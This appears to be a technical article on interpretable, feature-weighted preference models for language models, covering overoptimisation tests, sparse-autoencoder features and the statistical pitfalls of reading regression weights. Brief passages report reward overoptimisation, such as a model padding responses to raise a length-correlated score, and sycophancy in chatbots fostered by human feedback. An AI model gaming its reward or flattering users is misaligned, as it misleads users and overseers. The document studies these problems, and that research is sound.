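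This variance is easy to estimate for logistic regression. A judgement carries information about the weights in proportion to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), the second derivative of the log-loss with respect to z, which is ¼ when both options are equally likely to be chosen. So for an unpenalised model with p weights and predictions near 50%, the error variance of a score difference, averaged over the N training pairs, is about 4p/N. The table shows this estimate for 14 weights.

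| Judgements | Typical error in log-odds | What the error does to a true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 500 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 52% |

This is consistent with what Go and colleagues observed, and their penalty would have reduced the errors further. Fine-tuning adjusts up to 3 billion parameters, which gives a model far more ways to fit the noise in its sample.

Agreement between copies doesn't measure bias, however. A rule that always picked the longest response would pass this test perfectly. If judges care about a quality that isn't among the 14 features, both copies will miss it and still agree. The copies also share an extractor, so if it gives confident nonsense high marks for factuality, both will make the same mistake.

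As a partial check on bias, Go and colleagues compared their models with two reference models that other developers had trained on larger and more varied data. They used each reference model to pick the best of n responses, then scored its picks with their own models. All the scores rose with n, but the compositional models' scores stayed closer to the reference model's.

### Selecting harder against a known target

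Detecting overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of the selected responses, which would normally take a great deal of human judging. Go and colleagues instead followed the method of Gao and colleagues and used a reference model as the "gold" standard. The reference model labelled the training comparisons, and the researchers fitted each preference model to those labels and used it to select responses. They then scored the selected responses with the gold model to check whether they had really improved.

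The fitted model's average score rises with n by construction. To test whether the gold score rises with it, Go and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two scores across the values of n. A correlation of 1 means that the gold score rose every time the fitted model's score did.

| Fitted model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 features | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Flan-T5 features | 0.926 | 0.928 |
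| Standard model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On SHP, increasing n with the standard model had almost no consistent effect on gold quality. The gold models were themselves fine-tuned networks, not weighted sums, so the set-up did not favour the compositional models by design. The GPT-3.5 figures cover only n up to 16, and overoptimisation tends to appear at larger n, so the Flan-T5 row is the better comparison with the standard model. The measure also ignores the size of the changes, so a gold score that rises slightly gets the same correlation as one that rises steeply.

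Named features also let an overseer see which qualities the selection favours. In an appendix, Go and colleagues tracked the average feature scores of the selected responses against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far best-of-n sampling moves the output from the generator's usual responses. They calculated this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 at n = 16 and 4.5 at n = 256. The score for readability rose less than the scores for sufficient detail and consideration of the user's context. Beyond a certain n, the context score began to rise faster, and it ended the highest of all.

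Go and colleagues conclude that selection pushed the responses towards more detail instead of easier reading. A feature can rise because it has a large weight, because it correlates with another feature that has a large weight, or because the generator's responses vary a lot on it. A generator that sometimes answers in one word leaves much room for added detail, so a stronger generator might produce a different pattern. The plot is still useful as a warning, since an overseer who saw length rise while factuality stayed flat would know to stop.

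### Win rates and what the features add

In the last comparison, each preference model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. A win rate of 0.5 would mean that the preference model was no better than chance. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors over ten repetitions.

| Model that made the selection | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
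| GPT-3.5 features | 0.810 (one run) | 0.672 (one run) |
| Flan-T5 features | 0.742 ± 0.034 | 0.580 ± 0.045 |
| Standard model | 0.588 ± 0.030 | 0.564 ± 0.037 |
| Reference model, trained on more data | 0.829 ± 0.050 | 0.619 ± 0.060 |

On HH-RLHF, the model using Flan-T5 features beat the standard model by 15 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, its lead was under two points, which could easily be chance. The reference model, also a fine-tuned network, had the highest win rate on HH-RLHF, so the standard design does not appear to be weak in itself. The named features had the advantage with 20,000 comparisons, but a fine-tuned network did at least as well with a larger dataset. Go and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3.5 figures because they come from a single run.

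The choice of judge is a more serious weakness. Go and colleagues acknowledge that they used Claude 2 in place of people. Using a prompt written by other researchers, they told it to rate the responses' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. All four appear among the 13 features, almost word for word. A model that selects responses for those qualities has an advantage with a judge told to look for them, so part of the 15-point lead may come from this overlap.

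Go and colleagues also tested how many features the Flan-T5 version needs. They started with helpfulness and added the other features in order of weight size.

| Number of features | Win rate on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 0.707 ± 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.715 ± 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 ± 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 ± 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 ± 0.034 |

Helpfulness alone accounts for 12 of the 15 points by which the full model beat the standard one. With only one feature, the regression only needs to establish that the weight is positive, so a developer could have reached 0.707 without any human judgements. Most of the gain therefore came from asking a language model a direct question instead of fine-tuning it on a modest dataset. Go and colleagues likewise suggest that the dataset was too small for the standard model, while the prompted model could draw on its much larger general training.

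The other features may have added a few points, but the difference between 0.707 and 0.742 is smaller than its standard error. Extra features could help just by breaking ties, because when 16 responses are each scored out of ten, several will often share the top score. The slight drop after six features could also be due to chance, though Go and colleagues suggest that overlap between the features may have caused it.

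Go and colleagues ran two further tests on the extractor. First, they had GPT-3.5 reword every feature description, and the win rate was 0.717 ± 0.023, not significantly different from the original. They also tried Flan-T5 models ranging from 80 million to 3 billion parameters as extractors. Both the win rate and the agreement with the reference model improved steadily with size, though even a better extractor can only score the features on the list.

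### Letting a language model propose the features

A list written by hand contains only the features its writers thought of. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) replaced it with an automatic search. They took 1,000 preferred responses from each of the two datasets and had GPT-4o propose features that set each one apart from five others. They grouped similar proposals, kept one from each group, and dropped features that applied to fewer than 5% of the responses.

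In the last step, Bravansky and colleagues chose the features that best described the text. They gave a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the list of features that were true of a response and measured the probability it assigned to the response's words. They added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised this probability most. To avoid biases from the human labels, they did not take into account which response a judge had rejected. As a result, a feature can make the list because it describes the text well, even if judges don't care about it.

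They then had GPT-4 score the responses on each feature from 1 to 10, fitted the aggregator the same way Go and colleagues did, and compared the results with those from the original 14 features. Accuracy here is the share of unseen human judgements that the model predicts correctly.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
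| Best 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Best 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Best 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On HH-RLHF, 50 discovered features predicted people's choices slightly worse than 14 handwritten ones. The handwritten list seems to cover most of what an automatic search can find, at least for short chatbot answers. On SHP, the discovered features matched the handwritten ones when the two sets were the same size, and did better with 50.

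Accuracy and win rate diverged as the number of features grew. On SHP, the 50-feature set had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate, so a developer choosing among the four sets by accuracy would have picked the worst one for selecting responses. However, the two measures come from different tests. Accuracy is based on people's preferences between Reddit replies written by other people, while the win rate is based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of Flan-T5-Large's responses. The SHP preference data may also be noisy enough for a model with 50 weights to start to overfit, as Bravansky and colleagues suggest when they note that the five-feature model gave the most consistent scores there.

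### Features from inside the network

Features can also come from a language model's internal workings, which removes the need for hundreds of thousands of prompts. At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. Researchers train a network called a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct this list from a few active features out of many thousands. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme, such as computer code or offensive language.

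In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a preference model that uses such features. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and replaced the layers above it with a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. They then trained the weights on 80,000 comparisons with the usual log-loss. SARM therefore combines features in the same way as a compositional model, but it has tens of thousands of them instead of 14, and only a small fraction are active for any one response.

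The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for preference models, while the best of the twelve other models in the comparison scored 72.5. Two smaller versions scored 64.2 and 62.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the largest version's score fell to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on every word instead of the ends of sentences lowered the score to 71.5. These results show that a weighted sum can sit on top of a network without reducing accuracy, although much of the accuracy came from the network.

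The researchers also edited the model by hand, multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. The scores of safe answers to safety-related prompts went up, and the scores of other responses hardly changed. A readable model should allow this kind of correction, which is much harder to make in a standard preference model.

The features are harder to read than a handwritten list because they have no names until somebody supplies them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from the passages that activated it. It described one feature with a positive weight as covering communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but one of the three passages quoted for that feature is a chatbot's stock closing line inviting further questions. The feature may therefore reward politeness as much as ethics. Zhang and colleagues also continued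 to train the layers below the autoencoder while they fitted the weights, so a feature's meaning could change even though the autoencoder's own parameters were fixed. Any description therefore has to be based on the finished model.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from similar features but did not use a weighted sum. They found 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal representation, so they measured how far a response's representation points in each of the 256 directions. A small neural network then turned these 256 numbers into a score. This network can represent interactions between features, but an overseer can no longer read off what each feature contributed.

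With about 1,000 labelled examples for each task, the model picked the better response 94.4% and 90.2% of the time on two safety datasets and 93.6% of the time on a test of truthfulness. These figures are not comparable with the 69% for HH-RLHF, because the tasks are much narrower than general preference. Liu and colleagues also tried random directions, which gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on having found meaningful features.

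A version that used the full internal representation was slightly more accurate than SparseRM, at 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%. But when Liu and colleagues used it to filter training data for language models, those models scored slightly lower, at 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9, compared with 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 for SparseRM. They attribute this to SparseRM's selected directions changing less between the training data and the new responses. That would match Go and colleagues' finding that a restricted model holds up better under selection, but the differences are at most 1.2 points, and the safety tests had only 1,000 pairs each.

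### Combining text with measured features

A developer can also keep the fine-tuned network and add a few named features to it. The hybrid model of Oprea and Bâra adds four: response length, a toxicity score, whether the response is a refusal, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. Its score has three parts: a weighted sum of the network's representation of the text, a weighted sum of the four features, and products of the representation and the features to account for interactions between them.

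They tried ten language models on HH-RLHF, and adding the features improved all ten. The best was the network Go and colleagues had used as their reference model for this dataset. The table gives its pairwise accuracy and its ROC-AUC, which measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected responses (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Inputs | ROC-AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
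| Text only | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The four features' separate gains in accuracy add up to 16 points, but together they gained only 11, so they partly supply the same information. Even 11 points is surprisingly large, because the network already has the text that all four features come from. The three-point gain from length is also hard to explain, because preferred responses in HH-RLHF are on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones. The result needs independent replication before developers rely on it.

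The hybrid is also harder to interpret than a compositional model. The network can detect length and toxicity from the text, so the weight on length covers only the part of length's effect that the network has not already included. Setting that weight to zero would not remove the hybrid's preference for longer responses.

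## What a weight tells you and when it misleads

A compositional model scores a response using only named features, so we can tell exactly how each weight affects the score. It is harder to tell what a weight shows about the judges.

A weight is the change in the log-odds of a response being chosen when its score on one feature rises by one unit and all the other feature scores stay the same. Go and colleagues standardised their scores, so one unit is one standard deviation of the feature across the training responses. With GPT-3.5 as the extractor and HH-RLHF as the dataset, helpfulness had a weight of 0.246. One standard deviation of extra helpfulness therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.246, or about 1.28. This raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 56%, or from 90% to 92%.

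### One decision taken apart

The table breaks down the choice between the two answers about Java, as in the blue sky example, using the five feature scores that Go and colleagues published for them.

| Feature | Weight | Full sentence's lead over "Robots" | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.187 | 2.26 | 0.422 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.99 | 0.232 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.172 |
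| Considers the context | 0.043 | 2.36 | 0.101 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.93 |

Log-odds of 0.93 correspond to a probability of about 72% that a judge prefers the full sentence. The other nine features would probably raise this figure, because the full sentence is longer and more specific, and length and specificity both have positive weights.

Factuality accounts for almost half of the total, although two other features have larger weights. The sentence's lead on context is larger than its lead on factuality, but it adds little to the total because context has a small weight. If the two answers had tied on factuality, the total would have been 0.51 and the probability 62%.

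### Ranking features and editing the model

Overseers also use weights to rank the features by importance, but the ranking depends on the units. The spacing of the published scores implies that one standard deviation is about 2 marks out of ten for detail and 3.5 for factuality. Per mark, detail adds 0.116 to the log-odds, helpfulness 0.086, readability 0.059, factuality 0.053 and context 0.020. Detail therefore ranks above helpfulness, and readability above factuality, whereas both orders are reversed when the weights are per standard deviation. Weights per standard deviation suit questions about typical variation in the dataset, and weights per mark suit questions about improving a particular answer.

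The standard deviation also measures variation across all the training responses, whereas a judge compares two responses to one prompt. If the two responses to most prompts are equally factual, factuality will affect few comparisons, however large its weight. A developer can find out which features usually have the most effect by averaging the absolute value of each feature's contribution over the pairs in the dataset.

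A developer can also edit the model by changing its weights. Doubling the weight on factuality would raise the total for the Java pair from 0.93 to 1.35, and the probability from 72% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of edit when they strengthened SARM's safety feature. Removing a preference, such as the one for length in the hybrid model, is harder. Longer answers usually score higher on detail and specificity, so if a developer refits the model without length, the weights on those two features will probably grow to compensate.

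### Features that share credit

The table compares the weights Go and colleagues obtained with their two extractors. Here, features named after faults have new names that match the direction of their scale.

| Feature | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
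| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Freedom from bias | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Grasps the intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.27, although Go and colleagues describe them as generally consistent, except for a few features. Detail and factuality come second and third in both, but helpfulness falls from first to ninth, context rises from tenth to first, and readability changes sign. The human judgements came from the same dataset, so the judges' tastes can't explain these changes.

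Part of the explanation is that the features overlap. If readable answers are nearly always easy to understand, most pairs show only that judges like the two qualities together. The few pairs in which one answer is more readable and the other is easier to understand are the only ones that can show which quality matters. Suppose the differences in two features each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9, and the model is fitted to 10,000 judgements with predictions near 50%. Each weight then has a standard error of 0.046, compared with 0.020 if the features were unrelated. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.021, so the data determine the sum more precisely than how it is divided between the two features.

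The published weights fit this pattern. The 14 weights add up to 1.28 for GPT-3.5 and 1.31 for Flan-T5, so a response one standard deviation better on every feature would win 78% of the time under the first model and 79% under the second, even though the individual weights differ greatly between the two models. With Flan-T5, the weights for readability (−0.120) and ease of understanding (0.124) almost cancel. Someone who looked only at the readability weight might conclude that judges dislike readable answers.

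Overlap probably explains only part of the change in the weight on readability, because the change is more than four times what sampling error would typically produce in the example above. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 probably also gave high readability scores to different kinds of text. Fitting both regressions to many random resamples of the judgements would separate the two causes, because sampling error would appear as variation between fits that use the same extractor.

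An L2 penalty splits the credit evenly between two identical features, so a quality that would have a weight of 0.4 as one feature appears as two features with weights of 0.2 each. A developer who asks about detail in four different ways could make detail look like a minor concern.

Overlap between features can also give a sensible feature a negative weight. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) reports a linear regression on five features of Amazon software reviews, with weights of 0.79 for length, −0.07 for specificity and −0.10 for expertise. The paper, which proposes a rival way of setting weights, calls these results counter-intuitive because earlier research found that expertise and specificity make reviews more helpful. Both findings can be right. If expertise had a correlation of 0.5 with length (an invented figure) and the other features did not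 affect the result, expertise by itself would have a weight of −0.10 + 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.3. Expert reviews would then be more helpful on average but slightly less helpful than other reviews of the same length.

When features overlap, it is safest to add up their weights and interpret the total. An overseer should not interpret a weight's sign if the sign changes from one resample of the judgements to the next.

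### Holistic features and misleading names

Helpfulness has the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 model, but it is hardly a feature in the same sense as length. To score it, the extractor has to combine accuracy, detail and relevance into one judgement, which the weighted sum was supposed to do explicitly. The weight shows that people tend to prefer responses that GPT-3.5 scores as helpful, but not why they received those scores. Go and colleagues tested helpfulness alone and found that this one score can provide most of the model's predictive power.

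Including a holistic feature such as helpfulness also changes the meaning of the other weights. The weight on factuality then describes the effect of a more factual response when both responses have the same helpfulness score. But a factual error usually makes an answer less helpful too. Suppose one unit of factuality raises the helpfulness score by half a unit, and the weights are 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.1 on factuality. The full effect of factuality is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times its weight. Developers can avoid misreading the weight by leaving holistic features out, or by fitting the model both with and without them. A separate regression of the helpfulness score on the other features would show how the score depends on them.

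A feature's name can also mislead. The largest Flan-T5 weight belongs to "fail-to-consider-context", one of the features that are named after faults but scored so that higher is better. An extractor could also give biased responses high scores if it answered whether a response is biased and overlooked the scale. When Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the feature descriptions, it changed the bias description to ask whether the response is objective and impartial. A developer can catch such mistakes by scoring a few responses that are plainly biased or plainly neutral.

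Even a score that points the right way may not measure what people mean by its name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. The researchers measured each attribute both by computing a stand-in from the response's text and by averaging other participants' opinions of how well the model that wrote it did on that attribute. People who prioritized an attribute gave higher ratings to responses from models that others thought strong on it, but not to responses that merely scored higher on the stand-in. Because a stand-in's weight applies to whatever the program counts, developers should check each feature score against people's ratings of the same attribute before they interpret its weight.

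### Errors in the scores

An extractor's random mistakes shrink the fitted weight on the feature it scores. The mistakes add error to the recorded differences on that feature, so the judges' choices follow the recorded differences less closely than the true ones.

When features are correlated, one measured with error can lose some of its weight to one measured more accurately. Suppose that judges care only about detail, with a weight of 0.5, and that length correlates at 0.8 with true detail. A program counts length exactly, while half of the variation in the extractor's detail score is error. In a large sample, the fitted weights are about 0.19 on detail and 0.29 on length. An overseer would conclude that judges mainly reward length, which they don't care about. The predictions would be reasonable, but a language model trained on this score could raise it by padding its responses.

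Go and colleagues' scores were repeatable, but repeatable scores can still be wrong, and the errors are harder to notice because scoring a response again gives the same number. A developer can estimate the error by scoring each response with several rewordings of the question and measuring how much the scores disagree. Averaging those scores also reduces the error. In the example, if the errors from four rewordings were independent, the average would contain only 20% error, and the weights would become 0.33 on detail and 0.16 on length. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because one language model will make some of the same mistakes under every wording.

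### Features left out

Every list of features omits something that judges notice. Chen and colleagues found that properties the PRISM survey did not cover, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the textual stand-ins for the seven attributes.

If an omitted feature correlates with an included one, the included feature's weight will reflect part of the omitted feature's effect. Suppose judges give detail a weight of 0.2 and bulleted lists a weight of 0.3, and the two correlate at 0.5. A model without a feature for lists will give detail a weight of about 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35.

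In logistic regression, leaving out a feature can change the weights on the other features even when it is unrelated to them. Suppose factuality has a weight of 1, and in each pair one response scores one unit higher on it. Humour also affects the choice, favouring that response in half of the pairs and the other response in the rest. The table shows the weight on factuality when the model leaves out humour.

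| Effect of humour on the log-odds | Probability that judges prefer the more factual response | Weight on factuality without humour in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 1.00 |
| +1 or −1 | 88% or 50%, average 69% | 0.80 |
| +2 or −2 | 95% or 27%, average 61% | 0.45 |

The weight shrinks because the sigmoid is curved. Averaging 95% and 27% gives 61%, whose log-odds are 0.45, but the average of the two log-odds is 1. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives a medical example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 5 in each of two equal groups of patients but by only 4.1 in the two groups combined. Both groups are equally likely to receive the treatment, so uneven assignment doesn't explain the difference. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation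 with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that the gap grows with the omitted variable's influence on the outcome.

Leaving humour out makes the weight smaller because the data determine only each weight divided by the noise, and the omitted humour becomes part of the noise. For the same reason, adding a useful new feature often makes all the existing weights larger. Both weights are correct, but the weight of 1 applies when the difference in humour between the pair is known, including when it is zero, and the weight of 0.45 applies when nobody has measured humour.

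Comparing weights between models or datasets is risky for this reason. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) describes 100 simulated medical datasets in which the treatment's true coefficient was always 1. The odds ratios estimated at successive times still rose, purely because of non-collapsibility. A developer comparing successive rounds of preference data could likewise see a weight drift when the judges' priorities have not changed.

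Non-collapsibility pulls an estimate towards zero but never past it, according to *Rothman diagrams* (2023). So if a weight changes sign when a developer adds a feature, something else must be involved, such as overlap between the features or an interaction.

Extra features can also make a weight look less certain. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that adding a relevant variable makes the estimated odds ratio less precise, but can make it easier to detect that the effect is not zero. In the humour example with an effect of 2, if every pair differs by one unit of factuality, including humour multiplies the standard error of the factuality weight by about 1.8. The weight grows by a factor of 2.2, so the evidence that factuality matters is stronger.

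Average changes in probability avoid the problem. In the same example, going from no lead on factuality to a one-unit lead raises the probability by 7 percentage points when humour favours the response and by 15 when it doesn't, an average of 11. In the model without humour, the probability also rises by 11 points, from 50% to 61%. An overseer comparing two models should therefore use the average number of percentage points a feature adds over the same set of pairs.

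### Many judges and many prompts

A single set of weights describes a mixture of judges. If half of them like jokes (a weight of 1) and half dislike jokes equally strongly (a weight of −1), the fitted weight will be zero, and humour will seem irrelevant although every judge cares about it. Even when judges agree on the direction, the fitted weight isn't simply the average of their weights. Suppose half the judges give detail a weight of 2 and the other half ignore it. If one response leads by one unit of detail, 88% of the first group and 50% of the second will prefer it. The overall figure is 69%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.8, while the average weight is 1.

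Fitting separate weights for each judge takes more data than most datasets have. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between PRISM participants in how much several features, especially length, affected their ratings. But the median participant had only six conversations, so the individual weights were poorly estimated. Using information about the person improved the prediction of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model shared by everyone improved it by 1.11. A multilevel model is a reasonable compromise because it estimates the average weight and how widely judges vary around it, without relying on an exact weight for any one person.

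Another way to study disagreement is to compare each judge with the pooled model. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, did this for the 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and also gave an overall rating. Kitch and Shah fitted one flexible function to all the reviews and used it to calculate the overall rating implied by each reviewer's three scores. They estimate that replacing the actual ratings with the implied ones would have changed nearly 16% of the decisions, assuming for simplicity that the conference accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. They attribute the gaps between actual and implied ratings to reviewers' differing preferences, but some gaps may exist because a reviewer had a good reason for the rating that none of the three scores covers.

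Prompts vary as much as judges do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that which qualities people judge by, and how much each one matters, become clear only once the prompt and both responses are known. If so, a weight fitted to the whole dataset is an average over many different rules. That is probably true to some extent, but if every pair could have its own weights, they could not be estimated, because one judgement per pair would be consistent with almost any of them. A practical compromise is to add a few of the products of prompt properties and features described earlier.

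### How the sample can reverse a ranking

Weights also depend on which combinations of qualities are common in the data. Kitch and Shah prove that a linear model can give two criteria unequal weights even when the true rule treats them identically. Their result is for least squares, which fits a weighted sum to ratings by minimising the squared errors.

A hypothetical funder rates a proposal 1 if it is both feasible and novel, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two criteria would not change this rule. A researcher fits the sum a₁ × feasible + a₂ × novel to the ratings of 60 proposals, where each criterion is 1 if the proposal meets it and 0 if not.

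| Number of proposals | Feasible | Novel | Actual rating | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The total squared error is

10(1 − a₁ − a₂)² + 10a₁² + 40a₂²

Setting the slope with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

20a₁ + 10a₂ = 10

10a₁ + 50a₂ = 10

The solution is a₁ = 4/9 and a₂ = 1/9, so feasibility appears to matter four times as much as novelty. The sample contains 40 novel proposals that failed for being infeasible, and each of them pulls the weight on novelty towards zero. Only ten feasible proposals failed for lacking novelty and pull down the weight on feasibility. With ten proposals of each kind, both weights would have been 1/3.

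This model has no intercept. Adding one solves the problem in this sample, where an intercept of −1 and two weights of 1 reproduce all three ratings exactly. But if the sample also contains 40 proposals that are neither feasible nor novel, the model with an intercept gives feasibility a weight of 0.5 and novelty a weight of 0.2. In that larger sample, the two criteria are statistically independent, and each weight equals the share of proposals that meet the other criterion. Half of the proposals are novel and a fifth are feasible.

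The weights can even rank the features in the wrong order. Suppose a proposal is rated 0.25 if it is only feasible, 0 if it is only novel, and 1 if it is both, so feasibility alone leads to a higher rating than novelty alone. If the sample contains no proposals that are only novel, the model without an intercept gives feasibility a weight of 0.25 and novelty a weight of 0.75. These weights fit every rating in the sample perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem.

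Kitch and Shah apply this to a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues of how different experts weigh novelty and feasibility. The study found that evaluators with expertise in only one of two relevant fields gave novelty more weight than evaluators with expertise in both. Kitch and Shah point out that the same coefficients could arise if the opposite were true, though they do not show that it was.

The problem carries over to pairwise judgements. Suppose judges value a response only if it is both correct and relevant. If one response in a pair meets both conditions and the other doesn't, they choose it 90% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. Some pairs differ only in correctness, and both responses are relevant in 80% of these. Judges therefore prefer the correct response 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, and logistic regression gives correctness a weight of 1.52. The remaining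 pairs differ only in relevance, and both responses are correct in only 20% of these. The relevant response wins 58% of the time, which gives relevance a weight of 0.32. Correctness gets nearly five times the weight of relevance, even though the judges' rule treats them the same way.

One possible remedy is to measure importance by predictive value. Kitch and Shah use the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. They fit a flexible model to every possible subset of the criteria, record how much the prediction error falls when they add a given criterion to each subset, and take a weighted average of these gains. This accounts for interactions because the models need not be weighted sums.

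On the funder's 60 proposals, the method reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Always predicting the average rating gives a mean squared error of 0.139. The best prediction has an error of 0.083 using feasibility alone, 0.133 using novelty alone, and zero using both. Feasibility reduces the error by 0.056 when added first and by 0.133 when added after novelty, an average of 0.094. The average for novelty is 0.044. Feasibility therefore gets 68% of the credit and novelty 32%, a ratio of about two to one instead of four to one. The split is still unequal because the Shapley value measures how useful a criterion is for predicting ratings in this sample, where feasible proposals are rarer than novel ones. To learn the funder's rule, the researcher would do better to tabulate the average rating for each combination of criteria, which shows that neither criterion raises the rating without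 the other.

### Predicting a choice without explaining it

A model can predict choices well without identifying what caused them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) examined this by having language models judge pairs of options, such as two drugs. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, including efficacy and safety, and was better than the other on at least one. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the differences in these ratings and took the attribute that contributed most in favour of the predicted choice as the one that drove it. They also asked the judges which attribute mattered most.

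Across three themes and eight model settings, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute it identified as driving the choice matched the one the models named only 61.0% of the time. The gap was widest for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, when it chose between software options without extended reasoning. There, the regression predicted 86.5% of choices but matched the model's stated reason in only 36.8% of cases. Even 61% is a modest result, because the chosen option is better on at most three of the four attributes, and a guess among those would often be right.

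The mismatch doesn't show which account is wrong. Freedman and Toni call the regression a reconstruction of the models' decisions and do not treat it as the truth. Language models, like people, may give plausible reasons that had little to do with the choice. Freedman and Toni also checked whether attributes with larger contributions changed the choice more, by either removing one attribute from the description or setting it to medium for both options.

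In an experiment like this, the researchers decide which levels each option has, so a high safety rating is not tied to some hidden quality. In preference data, however, factual responses may also be longer, better organised and more confident, and the weight on factuality may reflect any of these that the features fail to capture. An overseer who only wants to predict judges' choices on similar responses can ignore this problem, but one who wants to know whether making answers more factual would please the judges needs an experiment. The most direct one is to correct the errors in a set of responses, keep the length and tone the same, and ask judges to compare each original with its corrected version.

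## What fitted weights have shown about people's judgements

Some researchers fit these regressions to use the weights as evidence of what judges reward, not to build a preference model. Much of the evidence that human feedback favours flattery, confidence and length comes from such studies.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five chatbots and investigated whether human feedback encourages it. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair side by side, as the human judges had, on about two dozen properties, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. For each property, GPT-4 picked the response that had more of it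 or called a tie, so every feature difference was +1, −1 or 0.

The researchers used Bayesian logistic regression, which combines the data with a prior (an assumption about the weights made in advance) to give a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single best one. Their prior was a Laplace distribution, which favours values near zero and has the same mathematical form as an L1 penalty. The prior's scale was 0.01, which for 15,000 pairs corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/(0.01 × 15,000), or about 0.007, on the average log-loss.

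No single feature moved the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of held-out judgements, while a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. With only 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the two results are indistinguishable. The researchers also used held-out accuracy to choose the scale of the prior, which may have slightly inflated the regression's accuracy.

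Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, even when Sharma and colleagues removed a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though in some of these checks an authoritative tone predicted choices better. Truthfulness also had a positive weight. The researchers concluded that the judgements in the data somewhat favour sycophancy, along with several better qualities.

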